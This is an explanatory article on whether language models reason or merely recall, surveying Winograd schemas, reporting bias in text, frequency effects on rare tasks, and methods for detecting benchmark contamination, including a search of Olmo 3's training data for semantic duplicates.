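# Testing whether AI models reason or recall, using everyday problems seldom written down

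## What are everyday tacit problems, and what could they show about a model?

An everyday tacit problem is a practical problem that most people solve from ordinary experience but seldom write about. Researchers give such problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. These models do well on many written exams, but their training text contains many exams, often with the answers. A problem that has seldom been written down might show whether a model can work out an answer or only repeat one from its training text.

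Two people need to carry a sofa through a doorway narrower than the sofa is deep. They see that it will not go in flat, so they stand it on end and swing it round the frame, backing off when an arm catches. Most people manage this without instruction because they can see the door and feel where the sofa sticks, and they have spent their lives moving things around obstacles. Afterwards they have no reason to write the solution down, since it worked for one sofa in one hall and anyone else there would have found it too.

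The sofa is still an imperfect example, because the general trick is written down. Allied's *How to Get a Couch Through a Door*, a moving company's advice page, describes standing the couch upright and rotating the lower end through the doorway. HireAHelper's *How to Get a Couch Through a Door* adds that a couch 36 inches deep can pass through a 30-inch door this way, because its V-shape curls around the jamb. No page covers this particular sofa, with a radiator behind the door and a banister a foot too close. A model that gives good advice about that hall may have worked it out, or it may have repeated the movers' standard trick, which happened to fit.

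### Retrieval, reasoning and the range between them

Retrieval means answering by reproducing or lightly adapting something seen in training. Reasoning means working out an answer from the facts of the case, so that the answer changes when the relevant facts change. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday prediction in people and language models, illustrates the difference with a falling glass. A person could have memorised that glasses break on tile, or could have a mental model of fragile objects and hard surfaces, which they could also use to predict what would happen on carpet, or to a jar on a floor they have never seen.

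These are the ends of a range, and much practical thinking falls in between. Someone who knows the sofa trick and now has to move a wardrobe may start from the remembered procedure, see that the wardrobe would hit the ceiling if it stood upright, and tip it on its side. It would be hard to say exactly where recall stopped and reasoning began.

Some recent models still show behaviour near the retrieval end. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they responded to how a problem looked rather than what it required. All nine ran without extended reasoning, in which a model generates intermediate steps before answering, so the result applies to their quick answers, which were probably not their best.

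Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. A contaminated test may measure memory while its designers believe it measures reasoning. A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the answer. For example, if the training data only covers brown sofas with fixed backs, a question about a green sofa is still the same problem, but a question about a sofa whose back unbolts is a different one.

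### Three senses of "tacit"

Some knowledge is tacit because everyone assumes it. People explaining how to catch a flight don't usually mention bringing the suitcase. They could state such facts immediately if asked, but writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias.

Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who gave tacit knowledge its name, used the term differently. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote of things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Similarly, we recognize an acquaintance at a glance, though almost any description of that person would fit millions of others. Such knowledge can still be taught, but Polanyi held that an instructor's words always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by practice.

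It is unclear how strong this claim is. The London School of Economics guide *Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes a weak reading, on which people can use a skill without anyone spelling out its rules, from a strong one, on which nobody could ever spell them out. It says that Polanyi moves between the two. A written test is compatible with the weak reading, but on the strong reading it could not test the skill itself, because neither the question nor the answer could contain that skill.

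A third kind of tacit knowledge consists of rules that people follow without noticing, such as some of those for English pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Her children are in elementary school" can follow "Ann has no children, but Barbara has two sons", with "her" meaning Barbara's. The same sentence sounds wrong after "Barbara has two sons, but Ann has no children". Speakers obey this constraint without effort, although linguists do not fully understand it.

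Philosophers have applied this third sense to the models themselves. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. On this definition, a model tacitly knows a rule if the rule is not stored explicitly but describes an internal structure that drives the model's behaviour. Behaving in line with the rule is not enough. For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slit pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits its behaviour, but not what mechanism produces that behaviour. Tests built from everyday problems have the same limit because they also measure only answers.

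Everyday tacit problems draw mostly on knowledge that is tacit in the first sense, presupposed facts. They cover skills such as balancing only to the extent that someone can ask about them in words.

### Which problems the test uses

The test depends on problems that come up often in life but seldom in text.

| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in life** | How long to boil an egg | How to unlock the front door with a full shopping bag in each hand and the key in a back pocket |
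| **Rare in life** | How to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river | Whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase |

Everyday tacit problems belong in the top right cell. Many recipes answer the egg question. The river crossing is an old puzzle that almost nobody has faced with a real goat, so a correct solution to the standard version is weak evidence of reasoning, since the model may be recalling it. The crocodile problem is at least as rare in text as the shopping bags problem, but people have no experience of it, so a test designer cannot count on them to find it easy or to agree on the answer.

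A problem can also move between cells when someone writes it down. This happened to the crocodile question when a computer scientist published it, and it will happen to the shopping bag problem if somebody puts it in a public test.

### What success shows, and why failure shows less

The argument for such tests runs as follows.

1. Most people solve the problem readily.
2. Neither the problem nor a close equivalent is in the model's training data.
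3. The model solves it, along with enough others like it to make luck an implausible explanation.
4. So the model did not recall the answer.

Luck is the easiest alternative to exclude. Random guessing gets a two-choice question right half the time, but it gets twenty in a row right only about once in a million attempts. The inference from success depends mostly on the second step, which is much harder to establish. It does not depend on the first step, which matters when a model fails because it shows that the problem has an answer and that finding it takes no special expertise.

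A model that did not recall the answer may still have recalled a procedure, as with the movers' trick, and applied it without checking whether it fitted the problem. To show that the model reasoned, a tester therefore has to change a relevant fact and see whether the answer changes with it.

Failure has more possible causes, one of which is a missing fact. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 proposal by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern for a test of machine understanding, gives the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." Adults who know styrofoam see at once that "it" refers to the table. Someone who has barely heard the word could well get this wrong without reasoning badly.

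Another cause is misreading, which happens to experts too. Ernest Davis, one of the three, once read that the novelist Jim Powell had found letters by the nineteenth-century writer George Meredith "to his great-great-grandmother". He and his co-authors later recounted that he took "his" to mean Meredith's and realized only further into the article that this was close to impossible, though he already had every fact he needed to see it.

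An answer may also be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous. In "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner", either man could have won, since Frank may be glad for his friend. A solver whose answer differs from the answer key here has not made a mistake.

If a problem really was absent from training, a model that solves it cannot have recalled the answer. A single failure does not rule out an ability to reason, because the model may only lack a fact that the problem depends on. Testers can check for this by asking about that fact separately. If a model correctly describes styrofoam as light and weak but still picks the ball, ignorance of styrofoam does not explain the error.

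### Crocodiles, trophies and suitcases

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto asked "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" in *On Our Best Behaviour*, his 2013 lecture accepting a research award. He meant it as a question nobody had asked before, so that looking it up would not help. A person pictures the short legs and the high fences and says no. Slashdot's *Why Computers Still Don't Understand People* quotes an article about Levesque's work that includes a similar question, whether an alligator can run the hundred-metre hurdles. A Google search for that question returned pages about the Florida Gators track and field team.

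The crocodile question has two weaknesses as a test item. First, "no" is the safe guess for any bizarre feat, so a program can answer correctly without considering legs or fences. Second, some crocodiles are more agile than people tend to picture. London's Royal Veterinary College (RVC, 2019) reported that at least eight species can gallop and bound. The answer is very likely still no, but a solver that hesitated because of this evidence could be marked wrong by an examiner who didn't know about it.

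Levesque had already proposed a format that removes the safe guess. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any cue that ignores the changed word, such as preferring the first noun, favours the same answer in both versions, so it is right only half the time.

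Levesque and colleagues also wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text would reliably give the answer. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The words "racecar" and "fast" are already associated, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. In brackets, they added the assumption that nobody had yet posted the answers on the web, recognizing the problem of contamination years before it became a general worry.

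Programs did poorly on the test at first. The only competition, held in 2016, offered a $25,000 prize, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the website that hosts the challenge. The best of six entries scored 58% on a qualifying set of sixty pronoun problems. Researchers later took language models trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on pronoun problems. Accuracy on the standard 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

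Some of that skill came from training on problems in the same format. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a much larger collection of similar problems, on which people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, stayed at chance (50.4%) after training on 160 of the new problems and reached 79.1% after training on 40,938. It scored only 58.9% when trained on an older collection of pronoun problems instead. A model that had the underlying common sense should not have needed tens of thousands of examples, or depended so much on which collection they came from.

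The original items had flaws as well. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, report that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple word association. For instance, roofs get repaired far more often than trees do. They also cite an analysis that identified lax scoring and the leakage of knowledge from huge training sets as problems. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) reworded the items in seven controlled ways and found marked differences in how models performed.

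Douglas Hofstadter, the author and cognitive scientist, had predicted something like this in an email to Davis in February 2011, saying that clever brute-force techniques would beat the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede the point and say their mistake was to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do, by drawing on common sense. They also note that the critical analysis they cite covered only models specially trained for the task, not the later ones that succeeded without such training. The scores therefore leave open whether those later models lacked common sense, partly because the assumption in brackets had failed, as the schemas had been on a public web page for years. Davis wrote sixty more in the autumn of 2015 and kept those private.

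## Which everyday knowledge is rare in text, and do models do worse on it?

Keeping a test private, as Davis did with his sixty schemas, keeps its wording out of the training data, but the knowledge needed to answer it may still be all over the web. Everyday tacit problems might avoid this, because writers may leave out the knowledge they require. Researchers have measured how much of this knowledge writers leave out and how far the gaps carry over into models.

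### What writers leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often things happen with how often people write about them. Many programs of the time gathered general knowledge from text and treated frequent statements as likely ones. Gordon and Van Durme doubted this and counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" occurs about fifteen times as often as "was on time". People mention their eyes about a thousand times as often as their gallbladders, though nearly everyone has both.

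According to official figures, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and planes 83 times in the United States in 2006. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so nobody writes that they paid for a book and then owned it. People also write about what they care about, so reporting bias is not simply a preference for the rare. They often mention brown hair, although it is common, and leave out an unusual scratch on somebody's arm because it doesn't matter.

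Their paper also lists knowledge that hardly anyone states, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, that people can't walk through walls, and that nobody can grab something out of reach. Everyday tacit problems depend heavily on facts like these. A man at his front door with a full shopping bag in each hand has to know that neither hand is free to get out his key, but he has no reason to write that down.

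### How a reader can learn what nobody states

Text may imply a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. Someone who writes that they dropped a glass *but* it didn't break shows that they expected it to break. "I hadn't slept in days" is only worth saying if people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme, who gave these examples, suggested mining such sentences for common sense. Similarly, a complaint about having to put the shopping down to find the keys implies that it is hard to unlock a door with full hands, and a sentence about walking into a kitchen implies that kitchens are bigger than people. One such sentence is weak evidence, but a language model trains on billions of sentences.

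Writers mention an object's colour mainly when it is not the expected one. In the Google Books collection, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with text and with models. On average, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

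Choosing the colour that most often precedes an object's name in Google Books gives the right answer for 43.9% of the 198 single-colour objects. RoBERTa, the best text-only model on these objects, did no better, scoring 42.9%.

Much larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, then among the largest models from OpenAI and Google, on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 named the typical colour of 82.3% of single-colour objects, the largest PaLM 80.8%, and the smallest GPT-3 19.7%. As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first matched the phrase counts more closely, but at the largest size they moved slightly away from the counts and much closer to human judgments. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and considered only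 one, calling picnic baskets red, a clear mistake.

This is good evidence that a model need not repeat the imbalances of the text it was trained on, but it is less clear how the large models avoided doing so. Liu and colleagues point out that counts of two- and three-word phrases miss longer passages that mention an object's usual colour, so the large models may simply have remembered more of those passages. They may also have learned how people use words like "most", which seldom go with an unusual colour, and that would be closer to inference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

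The wording of the question also mattered. The largest PaLM scored 80.8% with worked examples and 53.0% without them. A tester who gave no examples would have concluded that the model did not know the colours of many ordinary things.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Models have shown patchier knowledge of events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested which sentence in a pair five models scored as more probable. The models scored possible events above impossible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher", in 93% to 98% of pairs. They did worse when the odd sentence was unlikely but possible. In pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier event higher 74% to 84% of the time, while human ratings did so in 95% of pairs. Bigger models narrowed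 the gap but didn't close it. This second result is more relevant to everyday problems, because a bad answer to one usually describes something possible but unwise.

Even the strong result depended on easy comparisons. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences in which the possible event was unlikely and the impossible one used a word related to the topic. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket "by the explorer" or "by the brake". Every model they tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did no better than chance on these pairs. They also followed another family of models through training, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none rose above chance at any stage. Brakes are more closely associated with cars than explorers are, and this outweighed the fact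 that a brake cannot write a ticket.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because these were base models, which only continue text and have had no training in answering questions. The test also measured the probability the models gave a sentence, which depends on many things besides whether the event could happen. A current chatbot would almost certainly say no if asked directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

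Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the knowledge inside the models instead. They recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether the event was, say, improbable or impossible. Averaging the difference in activity over many pairs gave a direction in the model's internal space, and they checked whether new sentences fell in the right order along it. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method sorted events as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. The advantage held for pairs built like the explorer and the brake, so sentence probabilities had understated the knowledge in the models. They also report preliminary evidence that pushing a model's activity along such a direction changes what it writes, which suggests that the model uses the information and does not merely contain it.

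### What pictures add

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if nobody mentions it. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compared the colours people gave objects when labelling pictures with the colours Wikipedia gives for the same sorts of object. For things with one typical colour, the picture labels agreed with human judgment 80.2% of the time and Wikipedia 35.5%. The most common colour for a penguin in Wikipedia is blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article. The picture data is skewed too. Its typical mouse is black, because most of the mice in it are computer mice.

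Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text recovered objects' typical colours, shapes, materials and sizes better than text-only models, but still showed reporting bias. Paik and colleagues had earlier found the same for colour. One reason the bias remains is that models usually learn from captioned pictures, and caption writers also leave out the obvious.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, describe where one thing is relative to another. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". People writing captions also seldom count what is in a picture, mention what is absent from it, or say what happened before or after. Kamath and colleagues tested models on all four skills, which people found trivial. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on position but 22.2% on negation,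 where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7% on negation. Both models date from 2024, so these figures do not describe current systems.

In one family of models trained on LAION, more data and more parameters brought a clear improvement only in counting. Kamath and colleagues suggest an explanation that may reconcile this with the colour results, where size helped so much. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model learns little about one from examples of the other. If they are right, how well a model handles rare knowledge depends partly on whether it can assemble that knowledge from common pieces.

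Knowledge that is rare in text can also become common. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same hundred photographs under different instructions. Under the standard instructions of a popular dataset, 2 captions in 100 noted that something was absent, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for it. A developer who pays people to write down such obvious facts can therefore add knowledge to the training data that a test designer assumed was rare.

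Models trained on images still get some ordinary colours wrong. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses a board game in which players match words to squares on a colour chart. The models it covers agree with people about bananas, pumpkins and pigs, but place apples on a blue square. They put axolotls and toads on the same square, so that square looks like a default for words they could not match to a colour. Reporting bias can't explain the error, since hardly anyone writes about blue apples.

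### From rare facts to rare tasks

A problem can be rare even when every fact it needs is common, simply because people seldom set it. Arithmetic is a good place to study this, because anyone with the training text can count the numbers in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used models whose training text is public. They ranked the numbers in their test questions by how often each occurs in that text, and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking:

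$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{most frequent } 10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{least frequent } 10\%}$$

A solver that multiplies by a general method should have a Δ near zero. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly after seeing two examples, with a Δ of 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it answered 88.2% correctly, with a Δ of 16.8 points. It was more than twenty points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in the study occur millions of times in its training text. The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples, GPT-J got almost every question right, whatever the number.

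Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim, and their caution is justified because some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than exposure. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier for anyone to multiply. Someone multiplying by 24 in their head can also multiply by 4 and then by 6, but 23 is prime and can't be split this way.

A better test holds the difficulty roughly constant and varies only how common the task is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with seven pairs of tasks in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common there, even when a simple rule always gives the answer. The results matched this prediction for all seven pairs. Five of the pairs are below, with GPT-4's accuracy as of mid-2023.

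| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shift of 13 | about 50% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Put a sentence into a play language | Pig Latin, ending in "-ay" | 39% | Invented variant, ending in "-uv" | 13% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
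| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

How often people write about a shift explains the cipher result better than difficulty does. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, although anyone who can count back one letter and three letters can count back two. People write about shifts of one, three and thirteen more than others. A shift of one is the obvious example for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used three, and message boards use thirteen to hide text from casual readers.

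In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 mentions of alphabetical order for each mention of reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers provides a useful control because the usual terms for it, ascending and descending order, are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so it had no general trouble with going backwards.

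The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With the shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with odd words in a jumbled order. Its mistakes often turned strange text into normal text, as when it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead changed the rules of familiar tasks. In one task, models had to work out what a Python program would do if Python numbered the items in a list from one rather than zero. Models reliably did worse under the altered rules, and McCoy and colleagues regard this as a special case of their own finding. But besides being rare, an altered rule requires the solver to suppress a habit, as drivers must when they move to a country where traffic keeps to the other side. People find that hard even when they fully understand the new rule.

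### Reasoning models and rare tasks

GPT-4 answered these questions without a long chain of intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters.

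Scores that close to perfect could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden messages were improbable sentences, it again decoded a shift of thirteen better than a shift of twelve. o1 also used far more tokens (the chunks of text a model produces as it works) on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, even when it got both versions right.

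The model still did worse when the answer was improbable. On messages encoded with a shift of thirteen, its accuracy fell from 92% for the group with the most probable hidden sentences to 47% for the group with the least probable, even though the decoding rule was the same for all of them.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a quick, informal trial of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 decoded a message, but only after lengthy working in which it repeatedly questioned its result because the text "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode a message with a shift of three. This is a common task, since Caesar himself used that shift, but an encoded message is extremely improbable text. The trial is weak evidence alone, but it fits what happened with o1.

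Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better on ciphers this simple. But a high score on the original tasks would be weak evidence that the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. In o1, that gap appeared only when the tasks were hard enough to cause errors, so repeating the test on a current model would require harder tasks too.

### Does a frequency effect mean that a model is retrieving?

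A frequency effect shows that exposure matters, but it doesn't establish that these models were recalling memorised answers, because exposure also affects people who are reasoning. Most adults can recite the alphabet forwards but stumble when they try it backwards. Given time, they can still sort a list into reverse alphabetical order without having memorised sorted lists. Familiar subject matter can also help people reason.

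The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the gap. GPT-4 scored 82%, 2% and 76% on ciphers with shifts of one, two and three. If it had been using one general method and making occasional slips, all three should have been about equally hard. The scores look more like the result of separate methods for the ciphers it had encountered. The results for o1 look more like those of a practised person, who gets both the familiar and unfamiliar versions right but takes longer on the unfamiliar one.

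The pull towards probable answers has an explanation that does not require retrieval either. McCoy and colleagues describe it in terms of Bayes' rule, which here says

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If a model has mastered the cipher, the first term largely determines its answer. The less well it has learned the cipher, the more the second term matters. GPT-4 could barely decode messages with a shift of ten, and its answer was sometimes a famous quotation unrelated to the message, in one case "To be or not to be". People reading bad handwriting also rely on what the writer probably meant. They would very likely read "owl" as "own", which would usually be correct.

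*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated how to solve it with a formula or code. The study covered only a sample of the training text, so it cannot rule out that some answers appeared in the rest.

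If these models learned procedures from worked examples, much as students do, they did not solve problems with new numbers by retrieving stored answers. They would still do better on common tasks, because a model will learn a procedure better from thousands of examples than from a handful. A performance gap between common and rare tasks could therefore come from either storing answers or partly learning a method.

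Rarity in text is harder to measure for everyday problems than for ciphers. A researcher can count mentions of "reverse alphabetical order", but nobody can search for every passage that would help someone unlock a door while carrying two shopping bags. Advice about opening a door while holding a tray of drinks might teach the same lesson, so a problem that looks rare may be well covered.

A low score on rare problems also needs to be compared with the score on similar problems that are more likely to be written about. Suppose a model fails with the bags and the key but can explain how to carry a cup of coffee on crutches, which people with broken legs have good reason to ask about online. Both problems involve having no free hand, so the model plausibly failed the first because it had seen little text about it. If it fails at both, it may just be bad at problems about hands.

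## Can anyone show that a model has not met a problem before?

A researcher who has a model's training data can search it for an everyday problem and close variants of it, though nobody can find every passage that might help with the problem. How much an empty result proves depends on the search method and on what counts as the same problem.

### Matching words

The simplest method is to look for wording that the test questions share with the training data. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in test questions, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. These checks take little enough computation to run over a whole training set, and they work well when someone has copied a question onto a web page.

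Checks that search the training data for matching text stop working when someone rewords the question. Suppose a test asks, "How can I unlock my front door with a full shopping bag in each hand and the key in my back pocket?" A forum post in the training data reads, "My arms are full of groceries and my keys are in my jeans, so what's the quickest way into the house?" The longest run of words they share is "in my", so a search for longer matching phrases would miss the post.

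If the training data is secret, testers can examine the model instead. A membership test checks whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a question's exact wording, which would suggest that it trained on that wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that tests for memorisation usually also depend on matching strings, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model trained on the forum post.

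### Matching meaning

An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. Researchers treat two lists as arrows *a* and *b* and measure the angle between them:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the passages have little to do with each other. The forum post would probably score high against the test question. So might "Which shopping bags have a pocket for keys?", which is also about bags and keys but doesn't help with opening a door.

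For this reason, researchers use embeddings only to find the closest candidates, then have a language model judge whether each one poses the same problem. The model can recognize a duplicate that is worded differently, but it makes mistakes, and it never receives duplicates that the embedding step ranked too low.

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to look for semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item was to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did the same job with different code and names. A harder problem also counts if its solution includes the solution to the test item.

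They searched Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish. The search covered a random 1% of the pretraining text, from which the model first learned language, and all the data from the later stages that taught it to follow instructions, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they gave Gemini 3 Flash a hundred candidates to judge from the most similar 0.1% of each of five data sets.

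They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It recognised at least 96% of the training examples that restated a test problem. When the training problem was broader and contained the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and 16.5% for another. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

### What the search of Olmo 3 found

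Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of problems from four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains problems from programming competitions. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from clues, and the part of MuSR they used contains long murder mysteries with two suspects.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported the model's score. The team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

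Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The table may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data and probably removed some of the easy matches before the search began. But these duplicates were still in the cleaned data, which is what a model trains on.

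The result for MBPP is more reliable than the one for CodeForces. About 40% of the closest matches to MBPP exercises were duplicates, so a few wrong judgments would make no difference. Errors matter more for a claim that a problem has at least one duplicate among a hundred candidates, because a judge that wrongly accepted one candidate in a hundred would find a false duplicate for 63% of problems. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed most such errors. They consider their figures lower bounds, since the judge also missed real duplicates and they did not search 99% of the pretraining text.

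For MuSR they found nothing. The closest training passages reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and when the researchers read through the top matches they saw no duplicates and no problems of a similar kind. This is about as good as evidence of absence gets for a language model, and it is possible to say roughly how good. If *k* duplicates were scattered at random through the pretraining text, the chance that a 1% sample contained none of them would be

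$$P(\text{none in the sample}) = 0.99^{k}$$

The chance that the search would find nothing is 37% if there are 100 duplicates and 5% if there are 300. The empty search is therefore weak evidence against a hundred duplicates and fairly strong evidence against several hundred, assuming the search would have recognised one. Even several hundred would be a tiny share of the text. The estimated rate for an MBPP exercise was about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, and a rate close to that would have been obvious.

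Olmo 3's training data still included text about murders. Detective fiction often features suspects with a motive and no alibi, and a model could learn from it how to weigh such evidence without being trained on any puzzle like those in MuSR.

### Do near-copies raise scores?

To find out whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, meaning they trained the finished model further. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. They call these the seen and unseen halves. They also gave the model a related test to check whether any improvement extended beyond the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training.

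| Benchmark | Trained on | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories with the same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
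| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries helped the model just as much with the other half, so it can't simply have memorised who committed which murder. It had learned something about how these mysteries work, but its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning gains that extend to unseen items on the same test but not to related tests.

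How often would this happen in ordinary training? They took the rate they had estimated for MBPP:

$$0.40 \times 0.001 = 0.0004, \text{ or 4 in } 10{,}000$$

The 0.001 means the most similar 0.1% of the training data, and the 0.40 means that 40% of those examples were duplicates. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the second version of each model scored higher on the unseen mysteries than the first, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and 9.9 for Qwen3.

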